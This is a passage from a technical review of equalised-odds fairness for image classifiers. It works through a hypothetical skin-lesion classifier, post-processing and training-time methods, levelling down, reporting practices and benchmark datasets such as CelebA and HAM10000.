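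At a threshold of 0.3, the lesion classifier has an FPR of 0.28 and a TPR of 0.94 in group B, and 0.25 and 0.98 in group A. Moving group A to group B's rates would leave 42 missed cancers and 364 false alarms. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, the weighted total is 742, a little over half the total from flagging everyone.

Group B can reach this point with a single threshold. Group A's curve passes above it, so group A needs two thresholds. The classifier labels a lesion "benign" if it scores below both and "malignant" if it scores above both. For scores in between, it picks a label at random with a fixed probability. Hardt and colleagues note that each group can use one threshold and no randomness where the groups' curves cross.

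If all errors count equally, the score adds almost nothing to accuracy. The best of the three thresholds considered earlier is 0.7, with an accuracy of 0.834 instead of 0.832. At that threshold group B has a TPR of only 0.60, so the classifier would have to miss 40% of group A's cancers too. A developer who judges classifiers by accuracy alone could end up with this one.

### When the repair is the best possible method

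Hardt and colleagues prove that no classifier that satisfies equalised odds can beat the repair if the score is each person's true risk, given everything in the image and the person's group. Among patients in group A with a true risk of 0.3, for example, the images give no further information about who has cancer. A classifier's error rates and expected cost would therefore stay the same if each patient's image were swapped for that of a randomly chosen patient with the same group and risk. Its outputs would then depend only on the score and the group, so the repair could produce a classifier that performs equally well.

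Real scores only approximate the true risk. The paper's bound for this case assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1:

loss after the repair ≤ lowest possible loss under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

Among people with a given label in a given group, the share who score above a threshold may differ between the real score and the ideal one. The largest such difference, over all thresholds, labels and groups, is d. If d is 0.02, the repair loses at most 5.7 points more accuracy than the best possible method. If d is 0.05, the bound is 14 points, which is too loose to be useful. For images, nobody can calculate d, because nobody knows the ideal score.

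### The repair needs each person's group

The repair treats groups differently, so it requires each person's group whenever the classifier makes a prediction. A photograph rarely comes with this information. A clinic could ask the patient, but an app that sorts uploaded pictures might have to guess the group from the image.

Wrong guesses about group membership bring back part of the gap. Suppose the developer calculates the lesion repair using the correct groups, but the app then assigns 10% of each group to the other at random. The app therefore skips the random changes for some group A patients and applies them to some group B patients. The TPR becomes 0.792 in group A and 0.770 in group B. The gap is still much smaller than 12 points, but group B is now slightly worse off than before the repair.

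*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) considers group labels with noise deliberately added to protect privacy. The original 2016 procedure fails with such labels, but the paper gives a modified version that guarantees equalised odds for the true groups.

### Adding a penalty to the training loss

A developer can avoid this problem by reducing the gap during training. The model then needs group labels for the training images but not for new ones. A common way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

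L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × (|m_A1 − m_B1| + |m_A0 − m_B0|)

The first term is the average prediction loss over N images, where f(xᵢ) is the score for image i and θ stands for the model's parameters. In the penalty, m_A1 and m_A0 are the average scores of the malignant and benign lesions in group A, and m_B1 and m_B0 are the corresponding averages for group B. The developer chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives standard training. If malignant lesions average 0.85 in group A and 0.68 in group B, and benign lesions average 0.15 in group A and 0.08 in group B, the penalty is 0.24λ.

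As with the earlier penalty for image segmentation, average scores suit training but can match while the error rates at the threshold still differ.

*Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) compares three penalties on tabular data. The first uses the differences in false negative and false positive rates between groups. The second uses the covariance between group membership and the distance of misclassified cases from the decision boundary. The third compares the groups' distributions of predictions.

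Small groups are a problem for all such penalties because image models usually train on small batches. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test images. If their share of the training images is similar, a batch of 128 contains about one, and the penalty for that batch depends on a single image. This may be one reason the results of penalty methods vary so much between runs.

### Training under a constraint

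With a penalty, the developer has to find by trial and error which λ gives an acceptable gap. The reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap directly. It reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some errors count more than others.

For the lesion classifier, one of the constraints is that group A's TPR may exceed group B's by at most ε. The method gives this constraint a multiplier μ and minimises:

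error rate + μ × (TPR in A − TPR in B − ε)

Each missed cancer in group B lowers that group's TPR by 1/200, so it adds μ/200 to the total on top of its ordinary weight of 1/2,000. In group A, each missed cancer subtracts μ/500. With μ = 0.05, a miss in group B counts as 1.5 ordinary errors and a miss in group A as 0.8. The method trains a classifier with these weights, raises the multipliers of the constraints the classifier violates, and trains again. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

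Cruz and Hardt found that, on tabular data, the main version of this method took about ten times as long as training the underlying model once, because it trains models repeatedly. That much extra training could rule the method out for a large image model.

### Retraining only the last layer

In an image network, many layers turn pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer takes a weighted sum of these features to produce a score. Retraining only the last layer takes little computation, because each image's features stay the same and there are few weights to adjust. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed retraining the last layer on a set of images with balanced groups. LaBonte and colleagues later developed a version that selects images on which the original model does badly.

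Chai and colleagues add a separate constant to the score for each group. Their method first reduces the features to two numbers per image. It then estimates how these numbers are distributed in each combination of label and group, calculates the accuracy and the gap from the estimates, and chooses the weights and constants that maximise:

accuracy − λ × (TPR difference + FPR difference)

Changing the constants has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold, and the method can also change the weights, so it should do at least as well as group thresholds. Chai and colleagues prove that, if the ROC curves are concave, the method has strictly higher accuracy at a zero gap than randomly changing yes-or-no outputs. Because the constants depend on the group, it needs each person's group at prediction time, as the 2016 repair does.

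All last-layer methods are limited to the features that the earlier layers produce. If those layers have discarded the signs of melanoma that matter on darker skin, no choice of last-layer weights can recover them.

### Does changing the training beat the repair?

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that the repair can fail completely even when an accurate classifier satisfying equalised odds exists. In one version of their example, half of all cases are positive. Group membership matches the true label 95% of the time, and another feature matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative, with an error rate of 5%.

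The repair can use only the output and the group, which are identical here. The lowest error rate it can achieve is 50%, by treating everyone alike. A classifier that outputs the other feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

A score that reflected the true risk would avoid this failure because it would preserve the information in the other feature. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the problem returns if the model is limited, for instance to a linear formula with few features, because the best such formula again uses only the group. An image network might fail similarly if its features captured a stand-in for the group instead of evidence about the label.

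They therefore recommend reducing the gap during training and then applying the repair to what remains. They prove that the repair raises the error rate by at most the initial gap, measured as the larger of the TPR and FPR differences. For the lesion classifier, this limit is 12 points, and the actual increase is 4. A model that starts with a gap of 2 points would lose at most 2 points of accuracy.

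The two steps should use different data. A flexible model can satisfy a constraint on its training images and violate it on new ones, and in the worst case the violation grows with the model's flexibility. The repair adjusts only four numbers, so its remaining gap depends mainly on the number of images in the smallest combination of label and group. The proposal's weakness is that the exact version of its training step is computationally intractable, as Woodworth and colleagues show. In practice, developers have to use approximations such as the penalties above, and the guarantees no longer strictly apply.

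Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in real data. They trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, mostly from the American census, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They then applied group thresholds to the most accurate model for each task. At every size of gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the 95% confidence intervals.

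Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to postprocessing, which repairs a trained model by adjusting its decision thresholds for each group. Researchers often compared an exact repair with methods that left some of the gap in place, and the methods often started from models of different quality. To correct for the second problem, Cruz and Hardt use what they call "unprocessing", which means choosing the group thresholds that maximise a model's accuracy with no fairness requirement. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

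The lesion classifier shows why the choice of baseline matters. With a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B, its accuracy is 0.894, although the TPR gap grows to 30 points. The best version with equalised odds has an accuracy of 0.834, which is 6.0 points lower. Measuring from the original accuracy of 0.872 makes the loss appear to be only 3.8 points.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, so these methods sometimes produced better scores. But their advantage came from better prediction, and group thresholds could then trade accuracy for fairness as well as these methods did.

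The results fit the theory if scores on tabular data are close to the true risks, which Cruz and Hardt consider likely for the kind of model that usually won. They did not test images, and an image model that has seen few photographs of darker skin could have scores far from the true risks in group B. Changing the training would then help more. On CelebA, Chai and colleagues found that two last-layer methods had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than the 2016 repair, but their version of the repair changes yes-or-no outputs at random. Thresholds chosen separately for each group came much closer to the last-layer methods. Chai and colleagues also did not unprocess the models, so it is still unclear how much changing the training helps for images.

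### A limit set by the worst-served group

However good the method, the data may impose a cost. Zhong and Tandon derive a limit on accuracy that holds for every classifier. Let α be the share of positive cases, β the share of people in group A, and ε the largest TPR or FPR difference allowed. Let D_A be the largest value of TPR − FPR that any classifier can reach in group A, and D_B the same for group B. Then:

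accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(T₁, T₂)

T₁ = min(α, 1 − α) × D_B + β × ε

T₂ = min(α, 1 − α) × D_A + (1 − β) × ε

When ε is zero, the limit for both groups depends only on the smaller of D_A and D_B, which is the value for the group that is harder to classify. As ε grows, the limit rises linearly, with at most one change of slope.

Suppose no classifier could separate malignant from benign lesions better than the existing one does at its best threshold. Then D_A is 0.80 and D_B is 0.66. With α = 0.35, the limit under exact equalised odds is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.881. The best version of the classifier reaches only 0.834, so the limit holds but is not very informative, partly because the derivation undercounts the accuracy lost to false alarms when the two labels are not equally common.

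Zhong and Tandon estimated their limits for three tabular datasets:

| Dataset | No fairness requirement | Gap of at most 0.05 | Exact equalised odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.695 |
| Law School | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| Adult | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.890 |

The best achievable accuracy could be well below either limit, so the difference between the first and last columns does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness. The true limits could also be higher than these estimates, because Zhong and Tandon used small neural networks to estimate D, a method that tends to give values that are too low.

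The COMPAS estimates of D are also inconsistent with each other. They are 0.31 for white defendants, 0.34 for everyone else and 0.55 for all defendants together. The combined value can exceed the separate ones only because group membership helps to predict reoffending. Given the 39% reoffending rate that Chouldechova reported for white defendants, group membership could raise the combined value to about 0.40 at most. If 0.55 is the wrong figure, the limit on accuracy without a fairness requirement falls from 0.80 to about 0.73, and most of the apparent loss of accuracy disappears.

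### When equalised odds costs little

Dutta and colleagues argued in 2020 that the trade-off depends on the data. They used mismatched hypothesis testing, which studies how well a decision rule works on data whose distribution differs from the one it was designed for. In Zhong and Tandon's summary of the result, fairness and accuracy don't conflict for some distributions, but real datasets do show a trade-off. Chai and colleagues object that the analysis relies on strong assumptions about the data and the classifier.

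In the lesion example, suppose that better photographs of darker skin gave group B the same ROC curve as group A. The best accuracy would be 0.918 with free choice of thresholds and 0.911 under equalised odds, so the accuracy lost to equalised odds would fall from 6.0 points to less than one. Both accuracies are higher than the present 0.894, so better data would improve accuracy and fairness together.

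A small loss of accuracy remains because the base rates differ. Cancer is rarer in group B, so the threshold that maximises accuracy is higher there than in group A, but equalised odds requires both groups to share one operating point. This loss would also disappear if the classifier were perfect, or if the groups had the same base rate as well as the same curve.

### Measured frontiers for image models

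A frontier shows the highest accuracy achievable at each size of gap. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as a linear programme. With two labels and two groups, a classifier has eight rates (the true and false positive and negative rates in each group), which determine both its accuracy and its gap. The difficulty is specifying which combinations of rates are achievable, because without that limit the solution is always a perfect classifier.

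Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, estimate the frontier by training models. Their method minimises:

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × (dependence between features and group, within each true label)

They repeat the training for many values of λ and plot the accuracy and the gap for each. They also estimate a second frontier for an ideal model that knows the true labels. Under equalised odds, this frontier is almost flat at 100% accuracy because a perfect classifier has no gap.

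In the CelebA experiment, models predicted whether a face has high cheekbones, and the four groups were defined by sex and age. The frontier for models that learn from the images was about 20 points below the ideal one when a large gap was allowed and about 40 points below it when the gap had to be very small, so accuracy fell by roughly 20 points. On FairFace, where models classify faces by sex and the groups are seven races, there was no trade-off. The paper's model reached 97.9% accuracy with an average TPR and FPR difference of 1.1 points.

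They then compared these frontiers with over 1,000 existing image models, most of which were far from them. The most accurate models on the cheekbone task still had gaps of more than 11 points. On FairFace, a few models lay beyond the frontier for learning from the images, probably because their developers had trained them on much larger collections. That frontier therefore applies only to a particular set of training data.

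The frontier could also be too low because it comes from models that the researchers trained, and they acknowledge that their estimates are probably not optimal. Their method led to a 20-point loss, but a better method might lead to a smaller one.

Chai and colleagues train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CelebA to predict the "attractive" label, and measure its accuracy overall and for each sex. They also train it on each sex separately, and keep the higher of the two accuracies for each group. They assume that no fairness method can exceed these figures, then search for the combination of TPRs and FPRs that gives the highest accuracy at each size of gap. This highest accuracy barely changes as the gap shrinks, so they conclude that equalised odds doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

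This frontier is an upper bound on what fairness methods could achieve with that network. It may be unattainable, because the calculation limits only the accuracies and does not check whether any classifier can produce the TPRs and FPRs. With the lesion classifier's group accuracies of 0.900 and 0.844 as the limits, the same calculation finds that equalised odds does not reduce overall accuracy. Both groups could have a TPR of 0.993 and an FPR of 0.193, which keeps overall accuracy at 0.872. But at that FPR, the TPR is about 0.95 in group A and 0.84 in group B, based on the ROC points given earlier. No choice of thresholds would give a TPR of 0.993 at that FPR, so the developer would need a much better model.

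The assumption behind the bound could also fail. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than standard training, although only on tabular data.

Chai and colleagues' other results suggest that reducing the gap on CelebA lowers accuracy modestly. Their own method lost 1.1 points of accuracy and left a gap of 3.0%, measured as the sum of the TPR and FPR differences. They estimate that removing the gap entirely would lower accuracy by 2.9 points, using a formula that assumes normally distributed scores with equal variance. These figures can't be compared directly with the 20 points that Dehdashtian and colleagues found, because the labels, groups and networks were different.

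A developer with a trained model can get a more relevant estimate of the accuracy lost to equalised odds from the model's ROC curves for each group on held-out images. The best point under the lowest curve gives the accuracy with equalised odds, and the best separate thresholds give the accuracy without it. For the lesion classifier, the loss is 6.0 points, while the flat frontier would suggest no loss. Retraining or better images might reduce the loss, but the developer would have to train the new model to find out.

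## Reporting the gap together with accuracy

The 2016 repair closes the lesion classifier's gap, but labelling every lesion benign would also close it. Readers therefore need other figures alongside the gap to tell a corrected classifier from a useless one.

### Small gaps from poor classifiers

Published results have the same problem. One task in the NH-Fair benchmark, from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, is to classify whether a CelebA face has wavy hair, with women and men as the groups. A higher equalised odds score is better in this benchmark. BLIP-2, a general-purpose model that matches images to captions, was tested without any training on the task.

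| Classifier | Equalised odds score | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 81.91 | 86.57 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.24 | 47.38 |
| Always answering "no" | 100 | about 68 |

The last row is calculated from the 68% of photographs that show people without wavy hair. (The benchmark's dataset overview gives this split the labels for sex, apparently by mistake.) BLIP-2 looks much fairer than standard training, but it is correct less than half the time. Its accuracy is also 36.8% for one sex and 54.9% for the other, a difference of 18.1 points, compared with 6.8 under standard training.

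Accuracy below 68% here is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model has learned nothing useful. A model with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.70 in both groups would have an accuracy of 49%, yet it would predict "wavy" more often for wavy hair than for other hair.

In another NH-Fair task, models decide whether a person's face is visible, which it is in 33% of the images. CLIP-SFID, an image-and-text model that its developers adjusted to reduce bias, has the best equalised odds score (99.75) of the ten models in the benchmark's multimodal comparison. Its accuracy is 33.26%, about what it would get by answering "visible" every time.

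Fairness penalties can have a milder version of this effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. For CelebA's "attractive" label, with sex as the protected attribute, it cut the gap from 35.67 to 1.53 points. Accuracy fell from 78.14% to 65.05%, a relative loss of 17%. Always giving the more common label would score about 51%, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over that baseline. The paper's text reports accuracy losses below 3.1%, with one exception on another dataset, but the 17% loss in its own results contradicts this. The four rival penalties reduced accuracy by 16% to 20% on the same task, so the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's loss isn't unusually large.

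The gap in that row is also narrower than it may appear, because Liu and colleagues define it as the TPR difference alone. Their penalty also made the shares of positive predictions nearly equal, at 0.98 points apart. If both groups have the same TPR t and the same share s of positive predictions, a group with base rate p has:

FPR = t − (t − s) / (1 − p)

Suppose the groups are equally large, with hypothetical base rates of 0.70 for women and 0.30 for men. Then t − s equals the accuracy minus 0.5, or 0.15. The FPR is t − 0.50 for women and t − 0.21 for men, a difference of 29 points. A TPR gap of 1.5 points can therefore occur with a very large equalised odds gap.

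### A test for hidden collapse

Readers can often detect a nearly constant classifier even when a paper omits its TPR and FPR. The identity that links positive prediction rates to base rates under equalised odds also gives a limit when the gaps are small. It holds in each group, with all differences taken as absolute values:

TPR − FPR ≤ (difference in positive prediction rates + TPR difference + FPR difference) / (difference in base rates)

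If the equalised odds and demographic parity gaps are both near zero while the base rates clearly differ, TPR − FPR must also be near zero, so the classifier is close to useless. The repaired lesion classifier does not have this problem, because its TPR − FPR is 0.64, which is equal to its limit.

MCDP, a method that adds a fairness penalty during training, does not pass as easily. On the HAM10000 skin lesion images, where the groups are patients under 60 and patients aged 60 or over, it scores 99.52 for equalised odds and 99.58 for demographic parity in NH-Fair. The first score means that the TPR and FPR differences add up to 0.96 points, and the second means that the positive prediction rates differ by 0.42 points. Together these come to 1.38 points, so the numerator is 0.0138.

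According to the benchmark's dataset overview, 14% of the lesions are malignant and 29% of the patients are in the older group. The overview doesn't give the malignancy rate for each age group, so the calculation needs an assumption about how much more common malignancy is among older patients.

| Malignancy rate in older patients, relative to younger | Difference in base rates | Highest possible TPR − FPR |
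| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 times | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 4 times | 0.22 | 0.06 |

A large difference in base rates is plausible, since skin cancer becomes more common with age and the model with standard training flags the two age groups at rates about 18 percentage points apart. If malignancy is three times as common in older patients, an MCDP model that detected 10% of cancers would have to flag at least 2% of benign lesions.

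The standard deviations suggest that most of the runs collapsed completely. When five scores with a maximum of 100 average 100 − m, their standard deviation is at most 2m, and it equals 2m only if four of them are exactly 100. (This assumes that the calculation divides by five, as common software does by default.) For MCDP's equalised odds score, m is 0.48 and the reported standard deviation is 0.95. For demographic parity, the values are 0.42 and 0.85. Both standard deviations equal 2m, apart from rounding.

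The same is true of GapReg, another penalty method, which scores 98.15 ± 3.71 and 96.74 ± 6.52. Four such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. In four of the five runs, both methods probably gave every test lesion the same label, presumably "benign". This is an inference from the published averages, and the individual runs' confusion matrices would show whether it is correct.

The test is uninformative when the base rates are equal, because a good classifier can then have both gaps near zero. It is also uninformative when the limit exceeds 1, as happens for standard training on HAM10000 under the assumptions in the table.

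### Why AUC does not reveal the collapse

MCDP's AUC of 82.96 on HAM10000 looks respectable beside 88.35 for standard training. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It depends only on how the scores rank the lesions, while the equalised odds score depends on which lesions cross the threshold. If malignant lesions scored around 0.30 and benign ones around 0.10, the AUC could be high even though a threshold of 0.5 would label every lesion benign.

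When a table puts AUC next to a thresholded gap, the AUC therefore describes the model's scores, and the gap describes its decisions at one threshold. A clinic may not be able to get both results at once. It could lower the threshold to make use of MCDP's ranking, but the reported 99.52 depends on the original threshold and would no longer apply.

NH-Fair reports AUC for medical images because malignant lesions are rare. The concern is reasonable, since calling every HAM10000 lesion benign would give an accuracy of 86%. Balanced accuracy also accounts for the imbalance, but it still measures performance at the classifier's decision threshold. It is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, or 0.5 + (TPR − FPR)/2, so every constant classifier scores 0.5. With malignancy three times as common in older patients, MCDP's balanced accuracy could be at most 0.54 in either group.

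Comparing AUC with the difference in AUC between groups would at least be consistent, since neither uses a threshold. However, equal AUCs do not guarantee equal error rates, so an AUC difference cannot replace an equalised odds gap.

### Levelling down

A classifier can close its equalised odds gap without collapsing and still help nobody. Repairing the lesion classifier causes 60 more missed cancers in group A and changes nothing in group B. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down.

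In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of existing fairness methods on CelebA, including resampling, adversarial training and penalties. Averaged over 13 face attributes, the methods reduced the gap between men and women, but all of them also lowered accuracy in the group that was already worse off. When the researchers strengthened a penalty, both the gap and worst-group accuracy fell.

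Their explanation is that large image networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. A perfect classifier has no equalised odds gap, so a penalty calculated on those images has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from how badly the network generalises to each group. The penalty does not directly improve generalisation, but it can disturb training enough to make the network less accurate for every group, and the group it classifies better has more accuracy to lose. This argument applies less well when training is stopped early or images have several conflicting labels, because the training error then stays above zero.

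Zietlow and colleagues responded by generating synthetic faces to make the training data more varied. They defined four groups by sex and the attribute that the model predicts. With 160,000 training images, the adaptive version of their method raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%. It also reduced the sum of the TPR and FPR differences between the sexes from 30.9 to 19.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

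With two groups and 10,000 training images, the same method raised overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.57% and worst-group accuracy from 85.68% to 85.93%. The gap also grew, from 33.6 to 35.5 points. These changes are small, but a reader comparing the models by the gap alone would reject the one that was more accurate both overall and in its worst group.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the medical dataset HAM10000, a method called FSCL+ reduced the AUC difference between the sexes from 2.76 to 0.75 points, while AUC in the worse-served group fell from 82.78 to 81.76. This one-point loss could be noise, because the figures are averages of only three runs, and worst-group AUC on the same dataset varied by about 2 points between runs when NH-Fair compared age groups instead of sexes.

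### Can equality justify the loss?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers should reject levelling down. (Russell also worked on the vision study.) They object to making the better-served group worse off when its loss does not produce the other group's gain. In medicine, that loss directly injures patients. They add that harming one group only to make two numbers match shows too little concern for its members and wastes an opportunity to help those who were badly served. In their view, the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default" because its usual measures record only differences between groups.

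One reply is that equal error rates can matter in themselves. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, hold that inequality can be bad even when it makes nobody worse off. A more practical reply is that the groups may be competing. If two groups apply for the same jobs and a classifier recognises qualified applicants more reliably in one of them, the other group loses jobs as a result. Making the classifier less accurate for the favoured group can then help the other. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives also applies, since a developer whose main customers share the errors has more reason to collect better data.

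These replies have some force for hiring and lending, but little for the lesion classifier. Patients do not compete for correct diagnoses, so missing 60 more cancers in group A does not help find any in group B. Accepting the incentive argument would mean seriously harming those 60 patients for an improvement that might never come. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, partly because developers seldom measure what a justification would require. Even someone who values equality for its own sake needs to know what is lost to achieve it, so the disagreement does not justify leaving the losses out of a report.

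Their alternative is a minimum rate that every group must reach. For example, a hospital could require a TPR of at least 0.90 in both groups. The lesion classifier meets this at a threshold of 0.3, where its TPRs are 0.98 and 0.94. False alarms rise from 162 to 349, but the classifier misses fewer cancers in both groups.

### What to show beside the gap

The most useful addition is each group's TPR and FPR before and after the intervention. For two groups, these four pairs of numbers show whether a gap closed because one group's results improved or because the other's worsened, and they make a constant classifier easy to spot. They take up more room than a single score, and with twelve groups they may need an appendix.

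Worst-group accuracy is more compact, and Zietlow and colleagues recommend it as the main measure. They prefer it to the lowest TPR, which a model can maximise by labelling every image positive. But worst-group accuracy combines misses and false alarms. The worst group can also change, as it does from B to A in the lesion repair, so a report should name it.

The no-harm condition compares each group with its own result under standard training. For every group a, it requires:

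average loss of the new model in group a ≤ average loss of the standard model in group a

This condition rules out levelling down, but whether a classifier meets it depends on the choice of loss. If group A's TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and its FPR from 0.10 to 0.05, accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.905. The condition then holds for accuracy, although the classifier misses 20 more cancers. A poorly trained baseline also makes the condition easy to meet. Keeping the standard model unchanged meets it too, since no group does worse, but the gap stays the same.

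A method that meets the condition on validation images may not meet it on new ones. NH-Fair sorts methods by whether both groups gain accuracy, both lose it, or one gains while the other loses. GapReg fell into the same category on validation and test images for only two of the seven datasets.

Tan and colleagues' results on glaucoma images show why the equalised odds condition and the gap can diverge. Their system chooses between the standard model and a specialised one for each sex. One selection rule picks the better model for each group, and the other is also meant to keep the groups' results close.

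| Selection rule (averages of three runs) | AUC, group 1 | AUC, group 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model for both groups | 80.54 | 82.91 | 2.36 |
| Better model for each group | 81.20 | 83.54 | 2.34 |
| Small difference preferred | 81.20 | 82.91 | 1.81 |

The last rule satisfies the no-harm condition on average and has the smallest difference. But compared with the second rule, it leaves group 1 no better off and group 2 worse off. This is a mild form of levelling down relative to the models that were available, and a comparison with the standard model does not reveal it.

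A trade-off curve shows accuracy across a range of gaps, so it helps compare methods whose results are reported at different gaps. If one method has an accuracy of 0.86 at a gap of 0.05 and another has 0.84 at 0.02, neither is better on both measures, and only their curves can show which is more accurate at the same gap. For the lesion repair, a separate curve for each group would also show that only group A loses accuracy.

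Drawing a trade-off curve usually requires training many models, and every point has sampling error. Taufiq, Ton and Liu addressed both problems in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2024). They train one network that takes the weight of the fairness penalty as an input, so a single training run produces the whole curve. They then use held-out data to compute confidence intervals around it. A method that falls clearly on the worse side of the interval probably has room for improvement, while one inside it may be as good as the data allow. The limit on the better side is less certain because it depends on how close the trained network comes to the best possible one.

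### A completed reporting table

For a single classifier, the group rates and a few summary figures are enough. The tables below describe the lesion classifier on 2,000 test images, from one training run, with malignant as the positive class and a threshold of 0.5 for every group. We assume that the developer chose the repair's probabilities on separate validation images, where the classifier had the same error rates. Counts after the repair are averages because the repair changes outputs at random. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

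| By group | Before, A | Before, B | After, A | After, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant / benign images | 500 / 500 | 200 / 800 | 500 / 500 | 200 / 800 |
| TPR | 0.90 (0.87–0.92) | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) |
| FPR | 0.10 (0.08–0.13) | 0.14 (0.12–0.17) | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 0.14 (0.12–0.17) |
| Missed cancers | 50 | 44 | 110 | 44 |
| False alarms | 50 | 112 | 70 | 112 |
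| PPV | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.844 |

The second table adds a constant classifier for comparison. Its gap is the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR differences.

| Whole classifier | Before repair | After repair | Always "benign" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.12 (0.05–0.19) | 0 (0–0.08) | 0 |
| Difference in positive prediction rates | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0 |
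| Overall accuracy | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.650 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.871 | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.844 (group B) | 0.820 (group A) | 0.500 (group A) |
| No-harm condition, for accuracy | Baseline | Fails in group A | Fails in both groups |

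## What image classification benchmarks measure and find

Most tests of fairness methods for image classifiers reuse a few public datasets. The results depend on which label the researchers chose to predict, which groups they compared and how carefully they tuned each method.

### The usual datasets

The NH-Fair benchmark, from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, uses seven datasets. CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace contain photographs of faces. FACET contains photographs of people, whose faces are not always visible, and HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain images of skin conditions. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background takes the place of the protected attribute.

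| Dataset | Images | Label to predict | Largest class | Groups compared | Larger group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair or not | 68% | Women, men | 58% |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Sex | 52% | White, other | 58% |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Race (seven classes) | 19% | Women, men | 53% |
| FACET | 30,000 | Face visible or not | 67% | Women, men | 76% |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant or benign | 86% | Under 60, 60 and over | 71% |
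| Fitzpatrick17k | 17,000 | Malignant or benign | 86.5% | Lighter skin, darker skin | 52% |
| Waterbirds (test set) | 11,000 in total | Waterbird or landbird | 78% | Water background, land background | 50% |

NH-Fair normally uses 80% of the images for training and 10% for testing. For HAM10000, that leaves about 1,000 test images, of which about 140 show malignant lesions. If malignancy is three times as common in the older group, about 77 of these come from older patients and 63 from younger ones. If the true TPR were 0.70 in both groups, the standard error of the TPR difference would be 7.8 percentage points, so a fair classifier could easily show a gap of that size on one test set.

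On FACET, standard training reaches an accuracy of 67.55%, only slightly more than the 67% that always answering "not visible" would reach. Only one of the 13 fairness methods averages more than 68.1%, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.5 points between runs. The high equalised odds scores on FACET (96.47 out of 100 for standard training) therefore probably describe classifiers that have learned very little.

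NH-Fair includes Waterbirds because earlier fairness papers used it. It advises caution with the dataset, since many methods improve both accuracy and fairness there but not on photographs of people. The paper suggests this may be because a misleading background is easier to correct for than a difference between social groups.

### CelebA is many tasks

A result "on CelebA" could refer to any of the collection's 40 labels. NH-Fair uses wavy hair. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) both use blond hair. Chai and colleagues predict "attractive", Ganesh and colleagues smiling, and Dehdashtian and colleagues high cheekbones. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses whether the person is elderly.

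The gap varies greatly with the label being predicted. Under standard training, the TPR and FPR differences between women and men average 18.1 points for wavy hair in NH-Fair and 13.2 points for "attractive" in Chai and colleagues' results. For blond hair, Jung and colleagues report that the larger of the two differences is 47.1 points, so the average must be between 23.6 and 47.1. The blond hair gap is less precise than the others because the usual test set has only 180 blond men.

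The other datasets can be just as ambiguous. NH-Fair uses FairFace to predict race and compares its results for women and men, and its standard model is 67% accurate. Dehdashtian and colleagues used the same photographs to predict sex and compared their results across seven races, and their model was 98% accurate. These two FairFace results can't be used to compare the methods, because the tasks and groups differ.

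### How equalised odds entered vision research

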